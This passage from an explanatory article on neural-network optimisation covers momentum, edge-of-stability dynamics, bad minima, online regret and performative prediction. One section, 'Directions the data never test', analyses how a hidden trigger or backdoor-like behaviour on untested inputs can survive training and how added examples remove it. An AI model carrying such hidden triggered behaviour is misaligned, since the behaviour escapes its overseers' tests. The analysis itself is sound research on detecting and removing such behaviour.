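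With such an optimiser, the next step depends on the route a run has taken as well as its current point, so two runs at the same point can move in different directions. A run that reaches (1, 1) on the toy surface with momentum left over will continue past it, although the gradient there is zero.

The earlier argument that descent has no memory therefore needs a small qualification. The momentum contains only gradients from other points on the same surface, and with β₁ = 0.9 each gradient's weight halves about every seven steps. The optimiser also stores slopes rather than losses, so a model still can't build up credit by performing well.

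Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length. At (10, 10) on the toy surface both slopes are 990, and clipping to a length of 1 reduces them to about 0.71 each without changing the gradient's direction. But clipping each minibatch gradient separately can change the direction of the average. Suppose 99 batches out of 100 give a slope of 1 for some parameter and the last gives −150. The average slope is −0.51, so the loss falls as the parameter increases. After clipping to 1, the average becomes 0.98, so training on average decreases the parameter and moves it uphill.

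Clipping reduces the influence of rare, severe errors on training, which is a real weakness, though it does not change the loss surface. If a guard of the kind discussed in the previous section failed rarely but very badly, training would correct it less strongly than the average loss implies.

The omitted term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. In plain SGD, this is equivalent to training on the loss plus a fixed penalty on large parameters. This isn't true of AdamW, which rescales the gradient by P but not the shrinkage. Training with AdamW can therefore settle at a point that is not a minimum of the loss, with or without the penalty.

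### How step size selects a minimum

Step size can also determine which minimum a run reaches. If the original toy network starts at (4, 0.5), its output is 2 and its loss is 0.5. Very small steps lead from there to a nearby minimum at about (3.98, 0.25), while a step size of 0.19 gives a much more erratic path.

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.91 | −0.26 | 2.03 |
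| 2 | 3.81 | 1.24 | 6.85 |
| 3 | 2.94 | −1.44 | 13.68 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.48 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| End | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0 |

The loss rises to 27 times its initial value before the run lands on a different minimum altogether.

*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves that, from almost every starting point and for step sizes η up to a certain limit, gradient descent on a loss of this form reaches a global minimum where a² + b² is at most 2/η. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) restates the limit exactly. For a target of 1, η must not exceed the smaller of ⅓ and 4/(a² + b² + 4), calculated at the starting point. From (4, 0.5) the limit is about 0.198, so a step size of 0.19 qualifies, and a² + b² can be at most 10.5 at the end. Gradient descent with this step size therefore cannot end at the minimum that small steps reach, where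 a² + b² = 15.9.

### The edge of stability

The quantity a² + b² measures how sharply the toy surface curves at a minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

On a bowl, ½Sx², the sharpness is S everywhere, and each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the opposite side. For a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200. The textbook advice is therefore to choose a step size small enough to keep 2/η above the sharpness throughout training.

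In one experiment from *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, using all the images at every step. At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 more steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. But training did not break down. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. The paper calls this regime the edge of stability.

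The sharpness has a definite value at every point in parameter space, just as the loss does, so it rises during training because training moves to sharper points, not because the surface changes. In another run, the same researchers waited until the sharpness had settled at 200 and then cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. The sharper regions were already part of the surface, but the larger step size had kept training out of them. With the most common version of momentum, the threshold becomes (2 + 2β)/η, which at the original step size is 380 instead of 200 when β = 0.9. The sharpness levelled off at the threshold for each setting they tried.

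Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show more directly that this behavior does not require a moving surface in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They constructed a simple fixed function on which gradient descent behaves in the same way, and proved why gradient descent ends at a point with sharpness close to 2/η.

Why doesn't the swinging get out of hand? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give an explanation that builds on earlier work by Damian. Let w be the average position of the parameters, u the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along u. The gradient that the optimiser uses is approximately

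∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second changes sign as the parameters swing from side to side, so it averages out. The third keeps the same sign because x² is never negative, and it pushes the parameters towards regions of lower sharpness. When the sharpness is above 2/η, the swings grow, and larger swings reduce the sharpness faster. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the swings shrink.

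Averaging over the swings gives an equation for the smoothed path, which the paper calls a central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. At the edge, it takes whatever value keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In a test on an image model, gradient descent stayed close to this path over thousands of steps but drifted away from the path that ignores the swings.

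The extra term does not change the surface, although it looks like a penalty added to the loss, with a strength that varies during the run. The same equation describes descent on the original loss within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and the loss and the step size determine that region before training starts. The derivation of central flows is informal and covers only training that uses all the data at every step. It also does not explain why sharpness tends to rise, which remains an open question.

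Several papers from 2026 extend the analysis. Central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas in real training it first overshoots and then wobbles. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces this by giving the size of the swings an equation of its own. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the value of σ² from the dynamics instead of imposing it. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend central flow to momentum and Adam. They start from a function of two points,

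L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

This function is stationary at pairs of points w and w′ where gradient descent would either stay still, with w equal to w′, or alternate between the two forever. It is defined using only the original loss and the step size.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that under SGD the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches. Batch sharpness, their term for the average curvature of each minibatch's loss surface along that minibatch's gradient, settles at 2/η instead. They also distinguish two kinds of oscillation that can look alike. Noise from random batches makes the parameters jitter even in flat regions, and a larger step size only widens the jitter. When curvature causes the oscillation, a larger step size pushes the parameters out of the valley and the loss rises sharply. Their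 experiments used small image datasets.

Evidence from language models is recent. Analysing the Hessian of a large model takes a great deal of computation, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) used a less demanding measure in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, based on the smallest step size that would make the loss rise at the next step. They found that curvature kept rising during the training of OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. They found that the edge of stability was common but not universal, and that it disappeared when the step size became small enough late in training or when the batches were too small. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser,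 in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, and found that a generalised form of sharpness also levelled off in language models with up to 1 billion parameters.

### Coming to rest on a hilltop

An optimiser can also stop at a local maximum, the worst point in the neighbourhood. Ziyin and colleagues built an example with a single parameter, w, and a sampled loss of ½xw², where x is random. In one version, x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average of x is −½, so the average loss is −¼w², which has a local maximum at w = 0. Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss moves away from this maximum, multiplying w by 1.5 at every step if the step size is 1.

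SGD with the same step size behaves differently. When it draws x = 1, the step takes w to exactly 0, the top, where every later gradient is zero. When it draws x = −2, w triples. After ten steps, the chance that w has not reached 0 is 1 in 1,024. In that case w has grown 59,049-fold, so the average of w over many runs still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, even though almost every run is stuck at 0.

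The average surface does not change here. Each minibatch surface is either a bowl or a steep hill, and the bottom of the bowl is also the top of the average hill. A step that is too large for the slopes involved happens to land there. With these values of x, any constant step size between 0.5 and about 1.28 traps SGD, and a smaller one lets it escape. The example also depends on the noise vanishing at w = 0. Ziyin and colleagues present it as a worst case and do not claim that practical networks behave this way. Still, it rules out any general guarantee that SGD on a fixed surface ends at a local minimum.

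### Where training starts

Two runs with the same surface and optimiser can end in different places because they started in different places. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed how much this can matter. They first trained image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels, which forces a network to memorise. They then trained the same networks on the correct labels and compared them with networks that had started from ordinary random parameters. The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 test images.

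| Method of training on correct labels | Random start (%) | Start after random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SGD with a penalty on large parameters | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| SGD with data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| All three additions | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Accuracy on the training images was 100 per cent, or within a hundredth of a point of it, in every case. Both networks in the first row trained on the same surface and found parameters that classify every training image correctly, but one did far worse on new images. Random labels define a different surface, and training on it affected the second stage only by setting the starting point.

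The badly started network also hardly moved under plain SGD. It travelled about 0.2 times the length of its final parameter vector, compared with 0.95 times for the randomly started network. With all three additions, the badly started network travelled more than 12 times the length of its final vector.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the additions help by dramatically altering the landscape. That is right for the penalty and for data augmentation, which change the average loss from the first step of the second stage, but it can't be right for momentum, which changes only how the optimiser moves. Momentum alone closed almost the whole gap between the two starting points, so escaping a bad start does not require changing the surface.

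Fine-tuning deliberately starts from a pretrained model. Kalra and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning could move a model before the pretraining loss began to rise. Step sizes large enough to move the model past that point gave better results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while staying within it gave better results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The pretraining and fine-tuning datasets each define a fixed loss surface over the same parameters, and a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on the other.

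Long training can also leave a network less able to learn something new, an effect called loss of plasticity. It matters mainly when the data change.

### Poor minima in small and large networks

A bad starting point does the most lasting harm if it leads to a local minimum with a high loss. Even a single rectified linear unit can produce such a minimum. Let f(x) = v · max(0, wx), with one example that has input 1 and target 1. At w = −1, the unit outputs zero and the loss is ½. Small changes to w or v don't affect the loss, because the unit still outputs zero. This is a local minimum by the usual definition, though a flat one, and the loss is zero wherever w is positive and vw = 1.

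*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves more generally that networks with one layer of such units have a local minimum with a loss above ½ on any finite set of examples that a straight boundary can divide into the two correct classes. At this minimum, all the units are off for at least half of the examples, and the network classifies the others so confidently that they contribute no gradient. Training doesn't necessarily end up there. In one case the paper analyses, SGD will probably reach a poor local minimum if the network is small enough and a global minimum if it is large enough.

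Martinelli and colleagues, surveying earlier work, also report that extremely wide networks have no suboptimal minima under general conditions, while researchers have found whole families of them in networks with few or no spare neurons. Theorems about wide networks typically require a layer with at least as many neurons as there are training examples. No language model comes close to that, so the theorems don't establish whether large models in use have suboptimal minima.

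Cai and colleagues found directions in which the loss surface of a language model curves downward, throughout pretraining and across all the settings they varied. This negative curvature was weak, usually less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature, but it means the models were not in local minima. Their largest model had 787 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the same holds for the biggest models.

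Even in small networks, a minimum is hard to tell from a very gentle slope. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions while their input weights become equal. Training often ended up in one of these channels. The loss keeps falling along them, but so slowly that they look like flat local minima, like the valley with the weakening guard in the previous section.

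### Directions the data never test

Some directions on a loss surface are perfectly flat because no training example depends on them. The digit classifier in the previous section, an example of Leo Gao's with a hidden response to the factors of an enormous number, is an extreme case. A third parameter, c, reproduces the essential feature in the toy network:

f(x) = abx + c · max(0, x − 10)

If the only training input is 1, the second term is always zero, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)² for any value of c, and its slope with respect to c is zero everywhere. Suppose training ends with ab = 1. On the input 20, the network outputs 20 if c is 0 and 70 if c is 5, but the training loss is zero in both cases.

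Noise from random batches doesn't change the parameter c, since the slope for c is zero in every batch. Momentum and Adam don't change it either, because the gradients they accumulate for c are all zero. Weight decay would slowly shrink c, but it would also shrink any other parameter that the loss doesn't hold in place, whether that parameter's effect was harmful or useful.

In a real network, the hidden behaviour would probably share parameters with the visible behaviour. If the second term were bc · max(0, x − 10), training would still leave c alone but would change b, which would change the response to the input 20. Behaviour on untested inputs can therefore drift during training without anything in the loss to correct it. The absence of a gradient also means that training does not directly build a hidden trigger. One could appear only as a by-product of changes that reduce the loss on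 the training data, or because it was present at the start.

Engineers can remove the flat direction by adding an example that tests it. If the training set includes input 20 with target 20, and ab still equals 1, the slope for c on that example is 100c, so gradient descent quickly brings c to zero. Adding the example changes the loss surface, but engineers have to know which input to add. In Gao's example they can't, because nobody knows the factors.

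## Data that change over time or respond to the model

In all the training described so far, the data distribution stayed the same throughout each stage. Many systems, however, have to learn from data that keep changing. For these systems, whether the loss surface changes is a separate question from whether the model causes the change.

The toy network's loss is ½(ab − y)², so its minima lie wherever ab = y and move when the target y changes. If y is tomorrow's temperature, the minima move every day, but the network's predictions don't affect how they move. The predictions do have an effect if y is tomorrow's price of a share and investors buy the share when the network predicts a rise, because the purchases help determine the price and therefore where the next minima lie.

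*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives examples of data that change independently of the model and data that respond to it. A model trained on scans from one hospital may do badly at another that uses different machines, but the model did not cause that change. If a bank's model rates customers with more open credit lines as more reliable, however, customers may open more of them to improve their chances of a loan.

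### A new loss in every round

Online learning theory studies learners that act over many rounds. In each round, the learner picks an action, such as an item from a list or a complete setting of a model's parameters. The environment supplies a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss for its action. Theorists call the environment an adversary because they want guarantees that hold for any sequence of losses, including one designed to be difficult.

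An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of loss functions before the first round, while an adaptive adversary can react to what the learner has done. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious kind and competition with other agents in the stock market as an example of the adaptive kind.

Against an oblivious adversary, the loss surface changes from round to round, but the changes don't depend on the learner's actions. The sum of all the rounds' losses is therefore a fixed function of the action, and the natural benchmark is the single action with the lowest total loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of that action. A learner that loses 30 over 100 rounds, when the best single action would have lost 25, has a regret of 5. Theorists count an algorithm as successful if its regret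 grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

An adaptive adversary seems to need a different description, because its losses depend on the learner's behaviour. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, avoid this by writing the loss in round t as

f_t(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

where x₁ to x_t are all the learner's actions so far. In this notation the adaptive adversary also chooses every function in advance. The learner's earlier actions are just extra arguments, and each round shows the learner a slice of a larger fixed function, with those earlier actions held still.

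### Regret when the environment reacts

Ordinary regret is a poor measure against an adaptive adversary because it compares the learner's loss with the loss in an impossible situation, where the learner plays some action y in every round but the adversary still reacts to the actions the learner actually took. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore defined policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had played y in every round and the adversary had reacted to that.

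Ordinary regret can be zero when policy regret is large. Suppose a learner's first action is y with probability ½. The adversary sets the loss to 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and to 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected total loss is about 500. Its ordinary regret is zero because its actions after the first round don't affect the loss. But a learner that had played some other action from the start would have had no loss, so the policy regret is about 500. An adversary of this kind exists for every learner, so no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory.

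A learner can lower its ordinary regret by making every option worse. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, if one action always causes every option to have a loss of 1 in the next round, a learner that keeps playing it has almost no regret, because every alternative has the same loss.

The 2018 paper also describes a game in which no strategy does well on both measures. A player earns ½ in each round for repeating the same action and 1 for switching after two identical actions, but earns nothing in a round when the previous two actions differ. Repeating one action for 100 rounds earns about 50, the best total available. This player's ordinary regret is also about 50, because it is calculated as if the player could have earned the reward for switching in every round. A player can keep ordinary regret low in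 this game only by earning very little.

Both papers also describe cases where low policy regret is achievable. If the adversary remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for more than m rounds and record the average loss, most of which then reflects the adversary's full reaction. This converts an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, into one whose policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Arora and colleagues show that if two players in a repeated game each use an algorithm that has low ordinary regret and changes its behaviour only gradually, both also have low policy regret.

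### One task after another

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks, usually in an order set by people or outside events. Each task has its own fixed loss surface, as each stage of language-model training does, and the model has no influence on which one comes next. It carries over only its parameters, which are the starting point for the next task.

Loss of plasticity means that these starting points get worse. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new ones. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy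 shows that the network is learning less well.

The network classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it was doing only slightly better than a linear network, or worse than one, depending on the step size. A network with fresh random parameters should be able to learn the 2,000th task about as well as the first, so the cause is where the old network starts on the surface, rather than the surface itself. The same was true of the networks in the previous section that had first memorised random labels.

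Dohare and colleagues found two kinds of remedy for loss of plasticity. A penalty on large parameters, which changes the surface of every task, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. An algorithm they call continual backpropagation worked better. At each step it gives new random input weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units, which moves the network to a different point on the same surface. The standard tools Adam, dropout and normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse.

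They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk by reinforcement learning. With the friction of the floor held constant, the robot's performance under a standard algorithm improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. Although the environment stayed the same, the training data changed because the robot's behaviour changed.

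Language models can also become slower to learn new data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each turn lasted 5 billion tokens. After every cycle of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers reset the optimiser at the start of each task, so leftover momentum cannot explain the decline.

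They fitted a formula to the number of tasks before the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, more than the 5.9 trillion on which the Allen Institute trained its smaller Olmo 3 model. But that prediction is for a model more than 20 times larger than any in the experiment.

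Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that loss of plasticity can also build up while the data stay the same. When they mixed all eight languages from the start, the three smallest models still became slower at learning Vietnamese. The change was more gradual, at least for the largest of the three, which fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages took turns. None of the internal signs they measured, such as large parameters or inactive units, tracked the decline in every model.

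*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds, in experiments on four benchmarks, that networks keep their ability to learn much longer when one task blends into the next than when tasks switch abruptly. Standard tests may therefore exaggerate how much of this ability networks lose. The test with Vietnamese was an abrupt switch, even for the models whose training data never changed.

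### Predictions that change what they predict

In the examples with a fixed task order, a model affects its own future training only through its parameters. If its outputs affect the data, it can also affect its training through the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it describes. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

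Their framework distinguishes the model that produces the data from the model evaluated on them. The decoupled risk, R(φ, θ), is the average loss of a model with parameters θ on data produced by using a model with parameters φ. The performative risk, R(θ, θ), is the loss of a model on the data it produces.

They illustrate this with biased coins. Each coin has a label x, which is either 1 or −1, and a model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θx. Without feedback, the true probability would be ½ + μx. Using a model with parameter φ adds εφx to this probability, so ε measures the strength of the feedback. Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and let the loss be the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

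Write c for 0.2 + 0.2φ, so that the true probability is ½ + cx. The average loss has two parts: ¼ − c², which comes from the randomness of the coin, and (c − θ)², which comes from announcing the wrong probability. Adding them gives

R(φ, θ) = ¼ − 2(0.2 + 0.2φ)θ + θ²

Suppose the first data come from a model with θ = 0, which outputs ½ for every coin. An engineer fits a new model to these data, deploys it, collects new data and repeats the process.

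| Model in use, φ | Surface for the next model | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼ − 0.4θ + θ² | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | ¼ − 0.48θ + θ² | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | ¼ − 0.496θ + θ² | 0.248 |
| 0.25 | ¼ − 0.5θ + θ² | 0.25 |

Each row is a different loss surface, and the model in use determines which one the next model trains on. The sequence 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 approaches a stable point at 0.25, where the model is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

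Setting φ equal to θ gives the performative risk, ¼ − 0.4θ + 0.6θ². This is lowest at θ = 1/3, so the best model differs from the stable point.

| Model | θ | Announced chance of heads (x = 1) | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

Only the stable model predicts the right probabilities. The optimal model is overconfident, but its overconfidence makes the coins more biased and therefore easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the wrong probabilities raise it.

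The performative risk is a fixed function, like any other loss surface. Anyone who knows how the coins respond can calculate it for every θ before training starts. The decoupled risk is also fixed, as a function of two arguments, and retraining uses one slice of it at a time. Both risks are fixed only if the way the coins respond to a model stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data.

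Even with feedback, the stable point can also be the optimum. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of a model that forecasts the length of a car journey. If it forecasts a slow trip, fewer people take the route and the traffic improves. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain would add 10 minutes if the forecast stayed at 30, and each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 40 minutes makes the trip last 37.5. A forecast of 38 makes the trip last 38, so that forecast is stable, and it is also optimal because its loss is zero.

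### The slope that training leaves out

The coin example shows retraining stopping short of the best model. The reason is that a small change in θ affects the performative risk in two ways. It changes the model's predictions on the present data, and it changes the data. The slope is the sum of the two effects:

d/dθ R(θ, θ) = ∂R/∂θ + ∂R/∂φ, with both terms evaluated at φ = θ

Ordinary training uses only the first term because it treats the latest batch of data as given. For the coin, the first term is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.4θ. At the stable point, the first term is zero and the second is −0.1, so increasing θ would still lower the performative risk. Ordinary training leaves θ unchanged there because it omits the second term. At the optimum, the two terms are about 0.133 and −0.133, and they cancel.

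In the guard example, gradient descent could escape an apparent trap because it also followed the slope for the guard's strength. Here it follows only the slope for θ, and the new θ is then copied into φ regardless of the slope for φ. This copying lowers the loss in the coin example but can raise it in others.

The missing term is reassuring in one respect, because gradient descent on given data does not reward a model for making its own data easier to predict, though the model may do so by accident. Engineers can bring the second effect back if they try out several models in the real world and keep the one with the lowest measured loss. They would then be comparing performative risks, and would prefer the overconfident model at 1/3 to the accurate one at 0.25.

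How much the omission matters depends on the problem. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the data are numbers z whose average depends on the model's parameter θ, which lies between −1 and 1. The loss is zθ. If the average of z is θ + 0.5, the performative risk is θ² + 0.5θ. Its minimum is about −0.06, at θ = −0.25. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one step on each new set of data, settles at θ = −0.5. The risk there is 0, no better than at θ = 0. Refitting the model completely each time is worse, because θ then jumps back and forth between −1 and 1.

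Izzo and colleagues propose performative gradient descent, an algorithm that estimates the missing term by comparing data from several recent models. They prove that it approaches the optimum under certain assumptions, one of which is that engineers know the general form of the data's distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves whose centres move. Reinforcement learning provides a general way to estimate the missing term, since the expected return contains a similar term.

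### A test for a single surface

Training that does not descend the performative risk may still descend some other fixed function. It always does when there is only one parameter and the update rule is continuous. In the coin example, the update direction, 1.6θ − 0.4, is the slope of 0.8θ² − 0.4θ, which has its minimum at the stable point.

With two or more parameters there may be no such function. Let gᵢ(θ) be the slope that training uses for the parameter θᵢ. If these slopes come from one smooth function, then

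∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ for every pair i and j

because differentiating a function first by θᵢ and then by θⱼ gives the same result as the reverse order. If the slopes are smooth and defined everywhere in parameter space, the converse also holds: equal mixed derivatives guarantee that the function exists. An update rule that passes the test is a gradient field.

Suppose a firm forecasts the demand for two products relative to their usual sales, with a as the forecast for the first and b as the forecast for the second. A high forecast for the second product raises demand for the first, whose average becomes 0.5b. A high forecast for the first lowers demand for the second, whose average becomes −0.5a. With half the squared error as the loss for each forecast, training uses these slopes:

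- for a: a − 0.5b
- for b: b + 0.5a

The derivative of the first slope with respect to b is −0.5, and the derivative of the second with respect to a is 0.5. They differ, so no function has these slopes. If one did, its height would change by 0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 along the sides of the square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. These changes total 1, but they would have to total 0 because the path ends where it started.

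If a high forecast for the first product raised demand for the second instead, both derivatives would be −0.5, and training would descend the fixed function ½a² + ½b² − ½ab. Training can therefore follow a single surface even when the data depend on the model. The performative risk also exists in both versions, but training does not follow its slopes in either.

Training targets that depend on the model can have the same effect as data that depend on it. In reinforcement learning, temporal-difference learning estimates the future reward available from each situation by moving the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver (2013), in *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization*, point out that its update directions are not the gradient of any function. For example, in a cycle where situation A always leads to B, B to C, and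 C back to A, the target for A contains the estimate for B, but the target for B does not contain the estimate for A. The mixed derivatives therefore differ, whereas they would be equal if the updates followed a gradient. Training then has no surface to descend, though it may still settle at a point where the average update is zero.

### Examples chosen to be hard

Adversarial training, which makes a model robust against small disturbances to its inputs, does not move the loss surface, even though the training examples depend on θ. At each step, an algorithm searches for the disturbance, within a set size, that increases the loss most, and the model then trains on the disturbed example.

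Let the toy network's input be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, with a target of 1. At (2, 1), where ab = 2, the worst input is 1.1, which gives an output of 2.2 and a loss of 0.72. At (2, 0.4), where ab = 0.8, the worst input is 0.9, which gives an output of 0.72 and a loss of about 0.04. The worst input changes as the network trains. But the loss on the worst input is a definite function of the parameters,

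W(a, b) = ½(|ab − 1| + 0.1|ab|)²

and its value at every point is settled before training starts.

Training also follows the slopes of W. By Danskin's theorem, if there is only one worst input, the gradient of W is the ordinary gradient with that input held fixed. Training again leaves out the effect of θ on the data, but here the missing term is zero. If the worst input lies inside the permitted range, the loss is at a maximum there, so a slight shift in the input does not change the loss to first order. If it lies at an edge, as it does here, a slight change in θ does not move it. W has a corner at its minimum, ab = 1, where the inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are equally bad.

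Finding the exact worst input for a large network is usually impractical, so engineers use a high-loss input that they can find in a few steps. The updates then follow the slopes of W only approximately.

Some training methods choose existing examples according to the model's own errors. If an algorithm draws each example with a probability proportional to its current loss ℓᵢ, the average update is proportional to the sum of ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢ. This is the gradient of half the sum of the squared losses, so training still goes downhill on a fixed function, but that function is not the average loss. With three examples that share the input 1 and have targets 0, 0 and 3, the average loss is lowest at ab = 1, and the new function is lowest at about ab = 1.33. Engineers can recover the original surface by dividing each example's gradient by the probability of drawing it. If the probability depends on something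 other than the example's own loss, there may be no single function that training descends, and the test of mixed derivatives applies.

### When retraining settles

Whether or not a single surface exists, it matters in practice if repeated retraining comes to rest. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition that uses three constants:

- ε limits how far the distribution of the data shifts for each unit of change in the parameters.
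- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the smallest curvature that the loss has in any direction, and it must be above zero.

Retraining two different models, each on its own data, multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and εβ/γ is 0.2. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.2, taking it from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

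The condition also limits how much a model's outputs could influence later models. In the coin example, the feedback is weak enough that any one model's influence fades quickly. If someone deployed a coin model with θ = 0.9, repeated retraining would bring θ to 0.38, then 0.276, then about 0.255.

Retraining may never settle if the feedback is strong or abrupt. Suppose the outcome is always 0 when θ is at least ½ and always 1 when θ is lower, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that a stable point may not exist. Starting at θ = 0, retraining gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, because each new model fits the previous data perfectly but is completely wrong about the data it produces.

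Reversing the response gives a self-fulfilling prediction. If the outcome is 1 when θ is at least ½ and 0 when it is lower, both θ = 0 and θ = 1 are stable and have zero loss. Retraining moves a model that starts at 0.4 to 0, and one that starts at 0.6 to 1, so the first model's outputs determine which optimum its successors reach. This is about as close as retraining comes to a model creating its own optimum, but the performative risk is fixed and already had both optima.

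Abrupt responses are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

Collecting data and changing the model in use are separate steps, so engineers can decide how often to change the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare putting a new model into use after every gradient step with waiting for many steps. The data distribution stays the same as long as the model in use does, so training between two releases takes place on a fixed surface. In their experiments, frequent releases generally worked better when feedback was weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong. They also prove that repeated gradient descent converges with a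 suitable step size if ε is below γ/β, and that there are cases where it never converges if ε is equal to or above γ/β.

Until recently, nearly all results of this kind required weak, smooth feedback. Farina and Perdomo remove this requirement by allowing the learner to choose at random among several models for each prediction. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that if an algorithm has low ordinary regret, an even mixture of all the models it passes through is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond. The approximation error is the average regret per round.

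In the alternating example, if each new model fits all the data so far and not only the latest, θ goes from 0 to 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on. It eventually switches between ½ and values just below it, and the outcomes are half zeros and half ones. The average loss is then close to ¼, and no single model could do better on those outcomes.

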